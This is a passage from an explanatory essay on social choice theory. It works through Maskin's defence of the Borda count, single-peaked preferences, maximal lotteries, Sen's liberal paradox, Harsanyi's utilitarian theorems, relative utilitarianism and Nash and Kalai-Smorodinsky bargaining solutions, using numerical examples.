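Maskin, an economist at Harvard, thinks Arrow's condition is stronger than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, and that it excludes evidence about how much people care. Suppose 45% of voters rank the candidates P, R, Q and 55% rank them Q, P, R. Borda gives 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place. Counting each percentage point as one voter, P gets 245 points and Q gets 210. If the 45% switch to P, Q, R, then Q rises to 255 and beats P. Arrow's independence condition forbids this reversal. Maskin defends the reversal because ranking R between P and Q is a sign that the gap between them is large.

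His argument concerns an observer who, before seeing a voter's ranking, has no reason to think one option more likely than another to have any given utility. For that observer, the expected utility gap between two options is larger if the voter ranks a third option between them than if the voter ranks it above or below both.

Under Maskin's modified independence, the group's ranking of two options must stay the same if each person keeps the two in the same order with the same number of options between them. Plurality violates this condition in the Trump example, because Rubio's supporters had nobody between Kasich and Trump before or after the change.

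Maskin proves that exactly one rule combines modified independence with these requirements:

- The rule works for all strict rankings and meets May's three conditions, extended to more than two options.
- If separate parts of the electorate all produce the same ranking without ties, its top option also comes top when they vote together.
- The rule is continuous, which means roughly that a group preference can't appear only at the limit of a series of gradual changes.

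The rule is the Borda count, and the three friends' ballots show why it uses the weights it does. If we relabel the coast as the mountains, the mountains as the city and the city as the coast, we get the same three ballots, but each now belongs to a different friend. A rule that treats people and options equally must therefore produce a tie. Ana and Ben each rank the coast one place above the mountains, while Cleo ranks the mountains two places above the coast. For the result to be a tie, two one-place differences must balance one two-place difference, as they do in the Borda count.

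Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, none of whom is indifferent between options. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to a finite electorate by adding a condition that small changes in preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

I don't think the theorem proves that Borda should decide elections. Maskin's definition of a spoiler covers a candidate who moves from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. It doesn't cover the near-copies of W in the previous section, which made W win under Borda. Those copies sat between W and Y on group A's ballots, and modified independence allows the result to depend on that. Luce and Raiffa's two voters raise a related doubt, since the voter who ranked ninety-eight candidates between the two did not obviously care more about the outcome. Maskin's inference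 can hold on average but fail when somebody chooses which candidates to nominate.

In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken IIA differently, to a condition they call Coherent IIA. They show that only one method for deciding when one candidate defeats another satisfies this condition and five others.

### Preferences that fit on a line

Another way out is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. This is plausible for a tax rate, where each voter has an ideal level, or for candidates whom everyone places on the same left-right scale.

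The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible and Mama as cold as possible. Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by 2 to 1.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked on the same line, head-to-head majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Any option to the left of the median voter's favourite loses to it, because the median voter and everyone to the right form a majority that prefers it. Options to the right lose by the same argument.

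With an even number of voters, ties can make the group's preferences intransitive. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. Their preferences are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. We can fix this by adding one fixed, imaginary ballot that is single-peaked on the same line.

Our nine people don't fit on a line. X and W are each someone's last choice, so they would have to be at the two ends, with Y and Z between them. Group A likes W best and Y next, which puts Y beside W. Group B likes X best and Y next, which puts Y beside X. Y can't be beside both, because Z is also between them. Majority voting still ranks the four options without a cycle, in the order Y, Z, X, W. Sen found a weaker condition that explains this. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first of the three, or that nobody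 ranks second, or that nobody ranks last. Among W, X and Y, for instance, nobody ranks Y last.

How useful this is depends on the subject. Discussion may help people see a question along one dimension, and some evidence from polls taken after group deliberation supports this. The approach is much less promising for dividing money. If three selfish people share a cake by majority vote, two of them can always vote to split the third person's slice between themselves, so every division loses to another one.

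### Choosing by lottery

We could also give up the group ranking and ask only for a choice. A milder version keeps the ranking but requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. This gains very little, because Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule it allows has a set of oligarchs. They get their way when they all agree, and any one of them can veto a strict group preference that goes against their own.

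Lotteries give up more. Write m(x, y) for the margin of x over y, the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery that gives each option x the probability p(x) is a maximal lottery if, for every option y,

Σ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0, where the sum runs over all options x.

No single option beats the maximal lottery on average. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the nine people get Y.

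For the three friends, let c, m and t be the probabilities of the coast, the mountains and the city. Each margin in their cycle (coast over mountains, mountains over city, city over coast) is one vote, so the inequalities are:

- against the coast: t − m ≥ 0
- against the mountains: c − t ≥ 0
- against the city: m − c ≥ 0

Together they require t ≥ m ≥ c ≥ t, so all three probabilities are equal and each option gets one third.

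In a three-way cycle, each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the Oakland school board race, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes and the three margins add up to 902, so Hutchinson's chance would be 557/902, or about 62%. Manigo would have a 33% chance and Resnick 5%.

Many people would dislike settling an election this way, and a majority would still prefer someone else to whoever wins the draw. Extra support can also hurt the candidate who receives it. Suppose 50 voters who ranked Resnick just below Manigo now rank him just above Manigo. Resnick's margin over Manigo rises by 100, to 657, but his chance of winning falls from 5.1% to 4.6%, while Hutchinson's rises to about 66%. For three friends choosing a holiday, though, a fair draw seems sensible.

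### The Pareto condition and individual rights

Dropping the Pareto condition doesn't look like a promising way out of Arrow's theorem, because it would allow a rule that imposes the same ranking whatever people want. But Sen showed in 1970 that this seemingly harmless condition can conflict with individual rights.

His example has two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd reads it, or neither does. Their rankings are:

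| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Neither reads it |
| Prude | Neither reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so the group must rank "Lewd reads it" above "neither". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so the group must rank "neither" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition the group must also rank "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a cycle.

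Sen proved that no rule can handle all combinations of rankings, avoid cycles, meet the Pareto condition and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. This result, often called the liberal paradox, doesn't assume Arrow's independence condition or require a full group ranking. Measuring utilities more finely doesn't help, because a sum or product of utilities meets the Pareto condition. Such a rule therefore ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it" and must go against somebody's right.

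One response is to discount meddlesome preferences. Lewd and Prude conflict because each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. Ignoring those preferences removes the conflict, but someone has to decide which preferences are meddlesome. Other critics think Sen described rights wrongly, and that my right to read a book is a right to pick it up or leave it alone, not a power over how society ranks whole outcomes. This is a more natural account of a right, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If Lewd and Prude each exercise that right as they please, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

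### When do utilities help?

Arrow's theorem is about rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we collect cardinal utilities, as long as we can't compare one person's utilities with another's.

By independence, the group's ranking of X and Y may depend only on people's utilities for X and Y. Take a member of group B, with utilities of 16 for X and 6 for Y, and another person with 7 and 6.9. The second person's preference looks much weaker. But without a common scale, we can multiply that person's utilities by 100 and subtract 684, which also gives 16 and 6. We can rescale each person's utilities separately in this way, so for any one pair of options, the group can use only the information about which option each person prefers. This is the same information that rankings provide, so Arrow's proof applies.

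This argument fails if we can compare utilities between people. The sum rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, if gains are comparable, and the minimum rule meets them if levels are comparable. The sum rule depends on a common unit. In our example, X beats Y by 56 to 44, but if we divide group B's numbers by four, Y wins by 30.5 to 20.

A shared set of grades can also be enough to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose an odd number of people grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and we rank the options by their median grades. This meets all of Arrow's conditions, with independence now meaning that the group's ranking of two options depends only on their grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow came to accept that grading was a possibility outside his theorem. Grading relies on people meaning the same thing by "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains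 that if each voter may have a very different threshold for awarding a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility theorem applies.

Maskin doubts that cardinal information belongs in elections at all. The lottery method relies on attitudes to risk, and he questions whether these are morally relevant when the options are simply candidates. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate the strength of their preferences, even with two options. These are serious objections to putting utilities on a ballot, but less serious for a planner who can measure something like distance to a hospital.

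The product rule avoids Sen's result in a different way, because it doesn't require a common unit. If we divide group B's gains by four, the product for every option falls by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the order of the options doesn't change. But the rule requires a zero for each person, which the disagreement point supplies, and it ranks options sensibly only when everyone gains from them.

That zero brings a third outcome, "no decision", into every comparison. With a disagreement point of 0 for everyone, the product rule ranks Y above X. If no decision were worth 5.5 to each member of group B, their gains from X and Y would shrink to 10.5 and 0.5, and the rule would rank X above Y, even though nobody's utility for X or Y had changed. If "no decision" counts as one of the options, this violates Arrow's independence condition. The sum rule avoids this by assuming that one person's gain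 can be measured against another's.

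## What justifies adding up utilities?

The sum rule picks X for our nine people. On the shared unit we assumed, the totals are:

- X: 4 × 1 + 3 × 16 + 2 × 2 = 56
- Y: 4 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 44
- Z: 4 × 4 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 38
- W: 4 × 6 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 29

This result depends on the unit used for each group's utilities. If we halve group B's numbers, Y wins with 35, while X and Z get 32 each. X wins only if a unit of utility for a member of group B counts for more than 0.6 of a unit for anyone else.

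Even with an agreed unit, we would still need a reason to add the numbers instead of, say, multiplying them. The classical utilitarians offered very little justification. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, writes that Bentham never tries to justify summing. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave the first serious arguments for summing in the 1950s.

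### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is about lotteries. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state its assumptions, which are roughly these:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory, so the lottery method gives person i a utility function Uᵢ.
- Society's preferences over the same lotteries also obey expected utility theory, which gives a social utility function S.
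- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

The last assumption is a slightly stronger form of the Pareto condition. "Society" here can simply mean a person trying to judge what would be best for everyone. The theorem says that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

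S(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Harsanyi's theorem has many proofs, as Mongin (1994) notes in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, but an example with two people shows the idea. Suppose option P gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, option Q gives Ana 0 and Ben 10, and option R gives each of them 5. Suppose society considers P and Q equally good. Because society obeys expected utility theory, a coin toss between P and Q must then be exactly as good as either. Ana and Ben each expect 5 from the toss, which is what R gives them for certain, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so R is exactly as good as P.

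The same argument works with other odds. A lottery with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of Q gives Ana an expected utility of 7 and Ben an expected utility of 3, so an option that gives them 7 and 3 for certain is also as good as P. Society must therefore trade Ana's utility against Ben's at one fixed rate, however well off each of them is. If society had preferred P to Q, the rate would be different but still fixed, so in either case society ranks options by a weighted sum of the two utilities.

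This is a strong conclusion from assumptions that look harmless. Many people would say that R, which treats Ana and Ben equally, is better than P. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the step involving the coin toss, because the toss at least gives both people a chance. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If all nine people in our example have a weight of 1, X wins. If group B's members have a weight of one half, Y wins. W wins if each member of group A counts ten times as much as anyone else, and Z wins if each member of group C does. All these weights satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it doesn't rule out any of the four options.

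The weights also have no meaning apart from the utility functions they multiply. If we halve group B's utilities and double its weight, the social ranking stays the same. So although Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, it doesn't determine the units in which to measure each person's. Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that the weights need not be equal and that different observers could use different ones. He later proposed choosing everybody's utility function so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies it.

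### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had already published a different argument in 1953. In it, an observer will become one of the people in the society, with an equal chance of being each of them, and will have that person's preferences and circumstances. An observer who obeys expected utility theory will choose the option with the highest average utility. If the number of people is fixed, this option also has the highest sum.

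In our example, X gives the observer an average of 56/9, or about 6.2, while Y gives about 4.9. X is also riskier, because the observer has six chances in nine of getting 2 or less from it, but can't get less than 3 from Y.

The common unit now comes from the preferences of the observer, who must be able to compare being a member of group A when W wins with being a member of group B when X wins. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008) that this turns every comparison between people into a comparison that one person makes. This avoids Robbins's objection, but two observers may disagree about which life they would rather have, and their sums may then favour different options. It is also hard to imagine having somebody else's preferences. Mongin and Pivato remark that Alice can take on some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's features,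 but presumably not all of them.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people who don't know their place in society should not gamble with its most basic institutions. He thought they should instead make the prospects of the worst-off as good as possible, and measure those prospects by goods such as income and liberty, not by utility. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that if 16, 2 and 1 are the observer's own lottery-based utilities, they already include any dislike of the gamble. But this answer works only if expected utility theory is the right guide to such a choice, which Rawls denied.

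### Are lottery-based utilities a measure of well-being?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but not his claim to have defended utilitarianism. He objected that utilitarians want to add up well-being, while Harsanyi's numbers come from choices between lotteries, which may reflect something other than well-being. The economist John Weymark later formalized this objection.

Suppose a man prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. This might be because the second $500 would add less to his life than the first, or because he dislikes taking risks even though it would add just as much. The lottery method gives him the same utilities in both cases.

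This can change the result. Suppose all nine people in our example enjoy risk, so much so that each person's lottery-based utility is the square of his or her well-being. A member of group B then gets a well-being of 4 from X, not 16. Everyone still ranks the options in the same order, and all their choices between lotteries are the same. But the sum of well-being is highest for Y:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
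|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of lottery-based utilities | 29 | 56 | 44 | 38 |
| Sum of well-being | 14.8 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 18.5 |

Sen described the aggregation theorem as "primarily a representation theorem". He meant that it shows how we can write down society's preferences, but it doesn't show that society should add up anything that matters.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by supposing that a classical utilitarian accepts Harsanyi's assumptions. This person already has a measure of everyone's well-being and ranks options by its sum. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while obeying expected utility theory and the Pareto condition, and prove that well-being and lottery-based utility must then be the same quantity, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

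The earlier case in which lottery-based utility is the square of well-being shows why. Suppose P gives Ana a well-being of 4 and Ben 0, Q gives them 0 and 4, and R gives each of them 2. Total well-being is 4 in each option, so the utilitarian is indifferent between the three, and must also be indifferent between R and a coin toss between P and Q. But Ana and Ben judge lotteries by the squares, so for each of them the toss is an even chance of 16 or 0, which is worth 8, while R is worth only 4. Both prefer the toss, so by the Pareto condition the utilitarian must prefer it too, which contradicts the indifference.

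In the general proof, the utilitarian's ranking can be written both as a sum of well-being and as a weighted sum of lottery-based utilities. When people's utilities can vary independently enough, both can be true only if each person's two measures are on the same scale. Anyone who meets Harsanyi's assumptions, utilitarian or not, therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of well-being. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

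This answers the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. It doesn't show that utilitarianism is true, and Fleurbaey and Mongin don't claim that it does. Someone convinced that well-being and lottery-based utility differ can instead conclude that a utilitarian must violate either expected utility theory or the Pareto condition. Fleurbaey and Mongin regard doubts about those two conditions as the serious way to resist Harsanyi's argument.

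Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before the 1940s, "well-being" had no precise meaning that would settle whether one gain was twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word exact, so he was not confusing lottery-based utility with some other well-defined quantity. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". This seems right if the only alternative is a loose sense that some gains are bigger than others, but it is less convincing if we can measure happiness directly. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, still defends comparisons between people using Francis Edgeworth's unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. That unit resembles the just-noticeable differences that Luce and Raiffa criticised, though it counts steps in happiness instead of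 differences between options.

Even if Sen is right, part of Harsanyi's result still holds. Society still ranks options by a sum, but a sum of transformed well-being, such as its square or square root. The trade-off between Ana and Ben then doesn't depend on how well off Cleo is. *Harsanyi's trick* describes a more direct way to get this kind of sum, starting from the principle that people who fare equally well under two options should not affect how we rank them. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 that this principle is enough, given some modest further assumptions. But it supports the product rule as much as the sum rule, because ranking options by a product of gains is the same as ranking them by the sum of the gains' logarithms. Harsanyi needed the assumptions about risk to get a plain sum of utilities.

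### Giving everyone the same range

If no science can supply a common unit, we could choose one that seems fair. The best-known proposal is to set each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, keep the others in proportion, and add up the results. Person i's scaled utility for an option x is

(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(worst)) / (uᵢ(best) − uᵢ(worst)).

Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. The idea of the 0-to-1 scale is old. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow credited it in 1951 to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, apparently from a conversation. For our nine people, with a scale of 0 to 10 to avoid decimals, the scores are:

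| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member of group A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Each member of group B | 0 | 10 | 3⅓ | 2 |
| Each member of group C | 0 | 2½ | 5 | 10 |
| Total for all nine | 40 | 35 | 52 | 50 |

Y wins, and X drops from first place to last. The totals are the same as the score-voting totals given earlier, because score voting is relative utilitarianism if all voters use the full scale and score honestly. Voters don't have to compare themselves with anyone else, but the scale builds in a comparison by counting the step from each voter's worst option to their best equally.

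Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived relative utilitarianism from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. They argued that we can infer from people's preferences that Ana cares more than Ben about the choice between two options only by looking at how each of them ranks those two against other options. Arrow's independence condition forbids using that information. They mainly dropped the part of the condition that makes the group's ranking ignore changes in how strongly people feel, and relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the conditions they kept.

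Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a more recent derivation that starts from Harsanyi's theorem and is easier to follow. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by the equivalent change in the chance of getting that person's best option instead of their worst. A member of group A considers Y as good as an 80% chance of W and a 20% chance of X, so their preference for W over Y has a strength of 0.2. A member of group C considers Y as good as an even chance of Z or W, so their preference for Z over Y has a strength of 0.5.

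They then add a condition of impartiality: society must be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. By Harsanyi's theorem, moving from one lottery to the other raises social utility by the first person's weight times the strength of their preference, and lowers it by the second person's weight times the same strength. Society is indifferent only if these changes cancel out, which requires the two weights to be equal. Since this holds for any two people, everyone has the same weight.

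This fills the gap in Harsanyi's theorem, but only by assuming that strengths measured in this way are comparable between people. Karni and Weymark explicitly call this assumption a moral judgement. It treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, and they cite Robbins's view that such an assumption rests on ethical principle, not science. Weymark did much to develop Sen's objection, but that objection was to deriving utilitarianism from expected utility theory alone. It doesn't apply here because the proposal adds a stated value judgement.

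The judgement may still be unfair, because someone who would be content with any of the options has as much influence as someone whose livelihood depends on the choice. If the original numbers in our example share a unit, going from the worst option to the best is worth 15 to a member of group B and only 4 to a member of group C, but the scale counts both gains equally.

A more practical problem is that the scale depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fifth option, V, which is worth −4 to each member of group A and 1 to everyone else. V cannot win, since group A likes it much less than W and the other five people like the two equally. But it doubles group A's range, which halves the differences between that group's scores for the other options. Its scores become 10 for W, 9 for Y, 8 for Z and 5 for X, while the other groups' scores stay the same. The totals are now 58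 for Z, 56 for Y, 55 for X, 40 for W and 0 for V. Z wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original four options. Group C, whose favourite is Z, would therefore have a reason to nominate V.

We could prevent this by using every conceivable outcome to fix the scale before anyone draws up the list. But then someone has to decide what is conceivable, and a single terrible possibility can shrink a person's influence over every ordinary choice.

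Another way to set the unit is to give everyone's utilities the same variance. We subtract a person's average utility over the options and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the utilities are. This uses all of a person's utilities, not just the highest and lowest. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill have argued for it, MacAskill as a way of weighing rival moral theories when we are unsure which is right. If we count the four original options equally, Y wins again, with 2.1 to Z's 1.6, while W and X have negative totals. This method is just as sensitive to the list of options, since adding V makes Z the winner here too. Another problem is that adding an exact copy of an existing option changes people's variances, and therefore their units. The 0-to-1 scale avoids this because a copy doesn't change people's ranges.

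A more radical view is that we don't need to find a unit before making moral judgements. The philosopher Jake Nebel rejects John Broome's suggestion that saying one benefit counts for more than another just means that it would be better to bring about the first. If Broome is right, the sum agrees with our moral judgements because we use those judgements to measure the benefits. But then the sum can't help us choose between X and Y, since we would have to know which is better before we could work out the totals.

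### Sacrificing some people for others

If X wins, each member of group A gets 1, the lowest utility any option gives them, so that the three members of group B can have 16. Six of the nine people prefer Y. The sum rule doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats people as means to the social good, when each should count as an end.

Utilitarians can reply that such examples mislead us because we tend to think of utility as money. We are right to object to taking £1,000 from a poor person to give a rich person £1,100, but the sum rule would normally forbid this too, because an extra pound is usually worth less to the rich. The rule justifies large sacrifices only if the gains are still larger after allowing for this difference. Harsanyi also thought that Rawls's alternative, absolute priority for the worst-off, was worse. Fleurbaey and colleagues report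 that he rejected it because people acting together normally accept limited trade-offs between social groups. Absolute priority would rule out any benefit to the rest of society, however large, if it made the worst-off group even slightly worse off.

The reply is weaker when one person's utilities are enormous. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for someone who gains so much from everything that the sum rule would give them all of it. Nebel points out that Harsanyi's assumptions don't by themselves make utility monsters possible. They also require a further assumption, for example that utilities have no upper limit. Relative utilitarianism rules out utility monsters because nobody can gain or lose more than 1.

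But even with a limit on each person's utility, small gains to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. On the 0-to-1 scale, if eleven people each gain 0.1, their total of 1.1 outweighs one person's fall from the best option to the worst. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, which recommends the theorem, accepts that total utilitarianism may require extreme sacrifices and inequality. Those who find this unacceptable can reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions or deny that lottery-based utilities measure what matters. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues that applying the rule also requires precise comparisons of welfare and known probabilities, and that we have neither in most situations where we need ethics.

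## Why multiply utilities instead?

Unlike the sum rule, the product rule doesn't depend on a common unit. It came from work on a different problem. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked what two people should each expect to get from a deal that could benefit both of them.

### Two people and a deal

In one of Nash's examples, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. With the utilities Nash made up, the deal with the largest product of gains has Bill give Jack everything but the box and Jack give Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60.

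The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56 instead of 60). Handing it over reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter. If the numbers were amounts of money and the two could also pay each other, then under the product rule they would make the swaps with the largest total gain, 18, and use a payment to leave each of them 9 better off.

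Nash represented any such situation as a set of points, one for each possible agreement, whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. He set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, which for Bill and Jack means keeping their own goods. He assumed the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, because a coin toss between two agreements gives each person the average of their own utilities from the two. He also assumed that neither person's utility can grow without limit and that both people could gain from some agreement.

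A simpler case makes it easier to compare rules. Suppose Ana and Ben can reach any agreement that gives Ana a gain of u₁ and Ben a gain of u₂, neither below zero, as long as u₁ + 2u₂ is no more than 12. On the frontier, where u₁ + 2u₂ = 12, each unit Ben gives up allows Ana two more. Three rules choose three different points:

- The sum rule gives everything to Ana: (12, 0).
- The product rule chooses (6, 3). On the frontier u₁ = 12 − 2u₂, so the product is 12u₂ − 2u₂², which is largest at u₂ = 3.
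- If the gains must be equal, the best agreement is (4, 4).

At (6, 3), raising Ben's utility by 1% lowers Ana's by 1%. At any other point on the frontier, some small move would raise one person's utility by a larger percentage than it would lower the other's.

### Nash's four conditions

Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out as follows:

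- Pareto: no other possible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people's gains leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged, they gain the same amount.
- Scale: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which agreement the rule chooses. Adding a constant doesn't either, since the disagreement point moves too.
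- Nash's independence: removing agreements that the rule did not choose leaves the choice unchanged.

Many economists call both Nash's condition and Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the two conditions are different. Arrow's example of a candidate who dies removes an option, so it fits Nash's condition better than Arrow's own.

The product rule meets all four conditions. It meets the Pareto condition because raising one person's gain without lowering the other's raises the product, as long as both gains are positive. A change of scale multiplies every product by the same number, and the largest product remains the largest when other agreements are removed. If the set is symmetric and (a, b) has the largest product, then (b, a) has the same product. The midpoint between them would have a larger product unless a equals b, so the two people must gain equally.

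To see that no other rule meets all four, take any set of possible agreements and find the one with the largest product.

1. Change the two scales so that this agreement becomes (1, 1). For Ana and Ben, we divide her gains by 6 and his by 3. Call the rescaled gains v₁ and v₂.
2. No possible agreement now has v₁ + v₂ greater than 2. Suppose one did. By convexity, we can move a small fraction t of the way towards it from (1, 1). The product there is 1 + t(v₁ + v₂ − 2) + t²(v₁ − 1)(v₂ − 1). When t is small enough, the term in t outweighs the term in t², so the product is above 1. But we chose (1, 1) because it had the largest product.
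3. Enclose the set in a larger, symmetric one whose edge is the line v₁ + v₂ = 2. In the larger set, the Pareto and symmetry conditions leave only (1, 1).
4. Remove everything we added. Since (1, 1) is still possible, Nash's independence requires the rule to choose it from the original set too.
5. Return to the original scales. By the scale condition, the rule still chooses the same agreement, which is the one with the largest product.

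Dropping the symmetry condition also allows rules that raise each person's gain to a power before multiplying. Economists interpret the powers as bargaining strength. With powers of 2/3 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben, the chosen outcome changes from (6, 3) to (8, 2).

For Ana and Ben, the proof doesn't need Nash's independence condition. After the change of scales, the frontier is v₁ + v₂ = 2, so the set is symmetric, and any rule that meets the other three conditions must choose (6, 3).

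### The dispute over independence

Now suppose Ana can't gain more than 6 from any agreement. The agreement (6, 3) is still possible, so the product rule still chooses it. Ana then gets the most she could gain, while Ben gets half of his maximum of 6. Ben might argue that the cap has removed Ana's best prospects and that this should affect the deal.

The solution in Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, allows for Ben's argument. We first find the most each person could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. We then give both people the same proportion of their maximum, making that proportion as large as possible. Without the cap, the maximums are 12 and 6, and each person gets half, which gives (6, 3). With the cap, both maximums are 6, and each person gets two thirds, which gives (4, 4).

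Nash had already defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would settle on (6, 3) with every option open, they should be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue deals outside some smaller set that contains it. They would then face the smaller problem and should reach the same answer. This argument is convincing if (6, 3) was simply the best agreement, but less so if Ana got 6 partly because she could have held out for 12. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, gives the usual criticism that the condition holds the choice fixed even when losing some options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

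Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence with a monotonicity condition. If new agreements become possible and the most that Ana could gain stays the same, Ben shouldn't end up with less, and the same holds with the names reversed. The product rule violates this condition. It chooses (4, 4) from the symmetric set with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 6). If we add agreements to form the capped set, the most each person could gain is still 6, but the product rule now chooses (6, 3), which gives Ben one unit less.

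The same two sets show how Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem works. In the smaller set, the Pareto and symmetry conditions require (4, 4). Monotonicity then means neither person can get less than 4 in the larger set. No option in the larger set gives one person more than 4 without giving the other less than 4, so the choice must stay at (4, 4). Together with Nash's other three conditions, monotonicity allows only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

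The philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, based an account of justice on a similar idea. He treated fair cooperation as the result of an ideal bargain, in which people state their claims and then make concessions. His principle of "minimax relative concession" makes the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each concession as a proportion of what the person claimed. If two people each claim the most they could gain, the principle gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

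The solution works less well in larger groups. Suppose Ana gets 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, Ben gets the reverse, and Cleo gets 1 from both. A coin toss gives Ana and Ben half of their maximum and Cleo all of hers. To give all three the same proportion, we would have to halve Cleo's gain, which helps nobody. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Roth proved that no solution for larger groups can meet the Pareto condition and keep the other properties that single out this solution for two people.

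Another solution, from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gives everyone the same gain. It chooses (4, 4) with or without the cap. Kıbrıs notes that under this rule nobody loses when new agreements become possible, which is a stronger guarantee than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution offers. The rule also satisfies Nash's independence condition, but not the scale condition. If we double Ana's numbers, the frontier becomes u₁ + 4u₂ = 24 and the equal gains are 4.8 each, which in the original units is 2.4 for Ana and 4.8 for Ben. The rule therefore requires a common unit, as the sum rule does.

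| Rule | Without the cap | Ana capped at 6 | Needs a common unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (12, 0) | (6, 3) | Yes |
| Product | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | No |
| Equal gains | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Yes |

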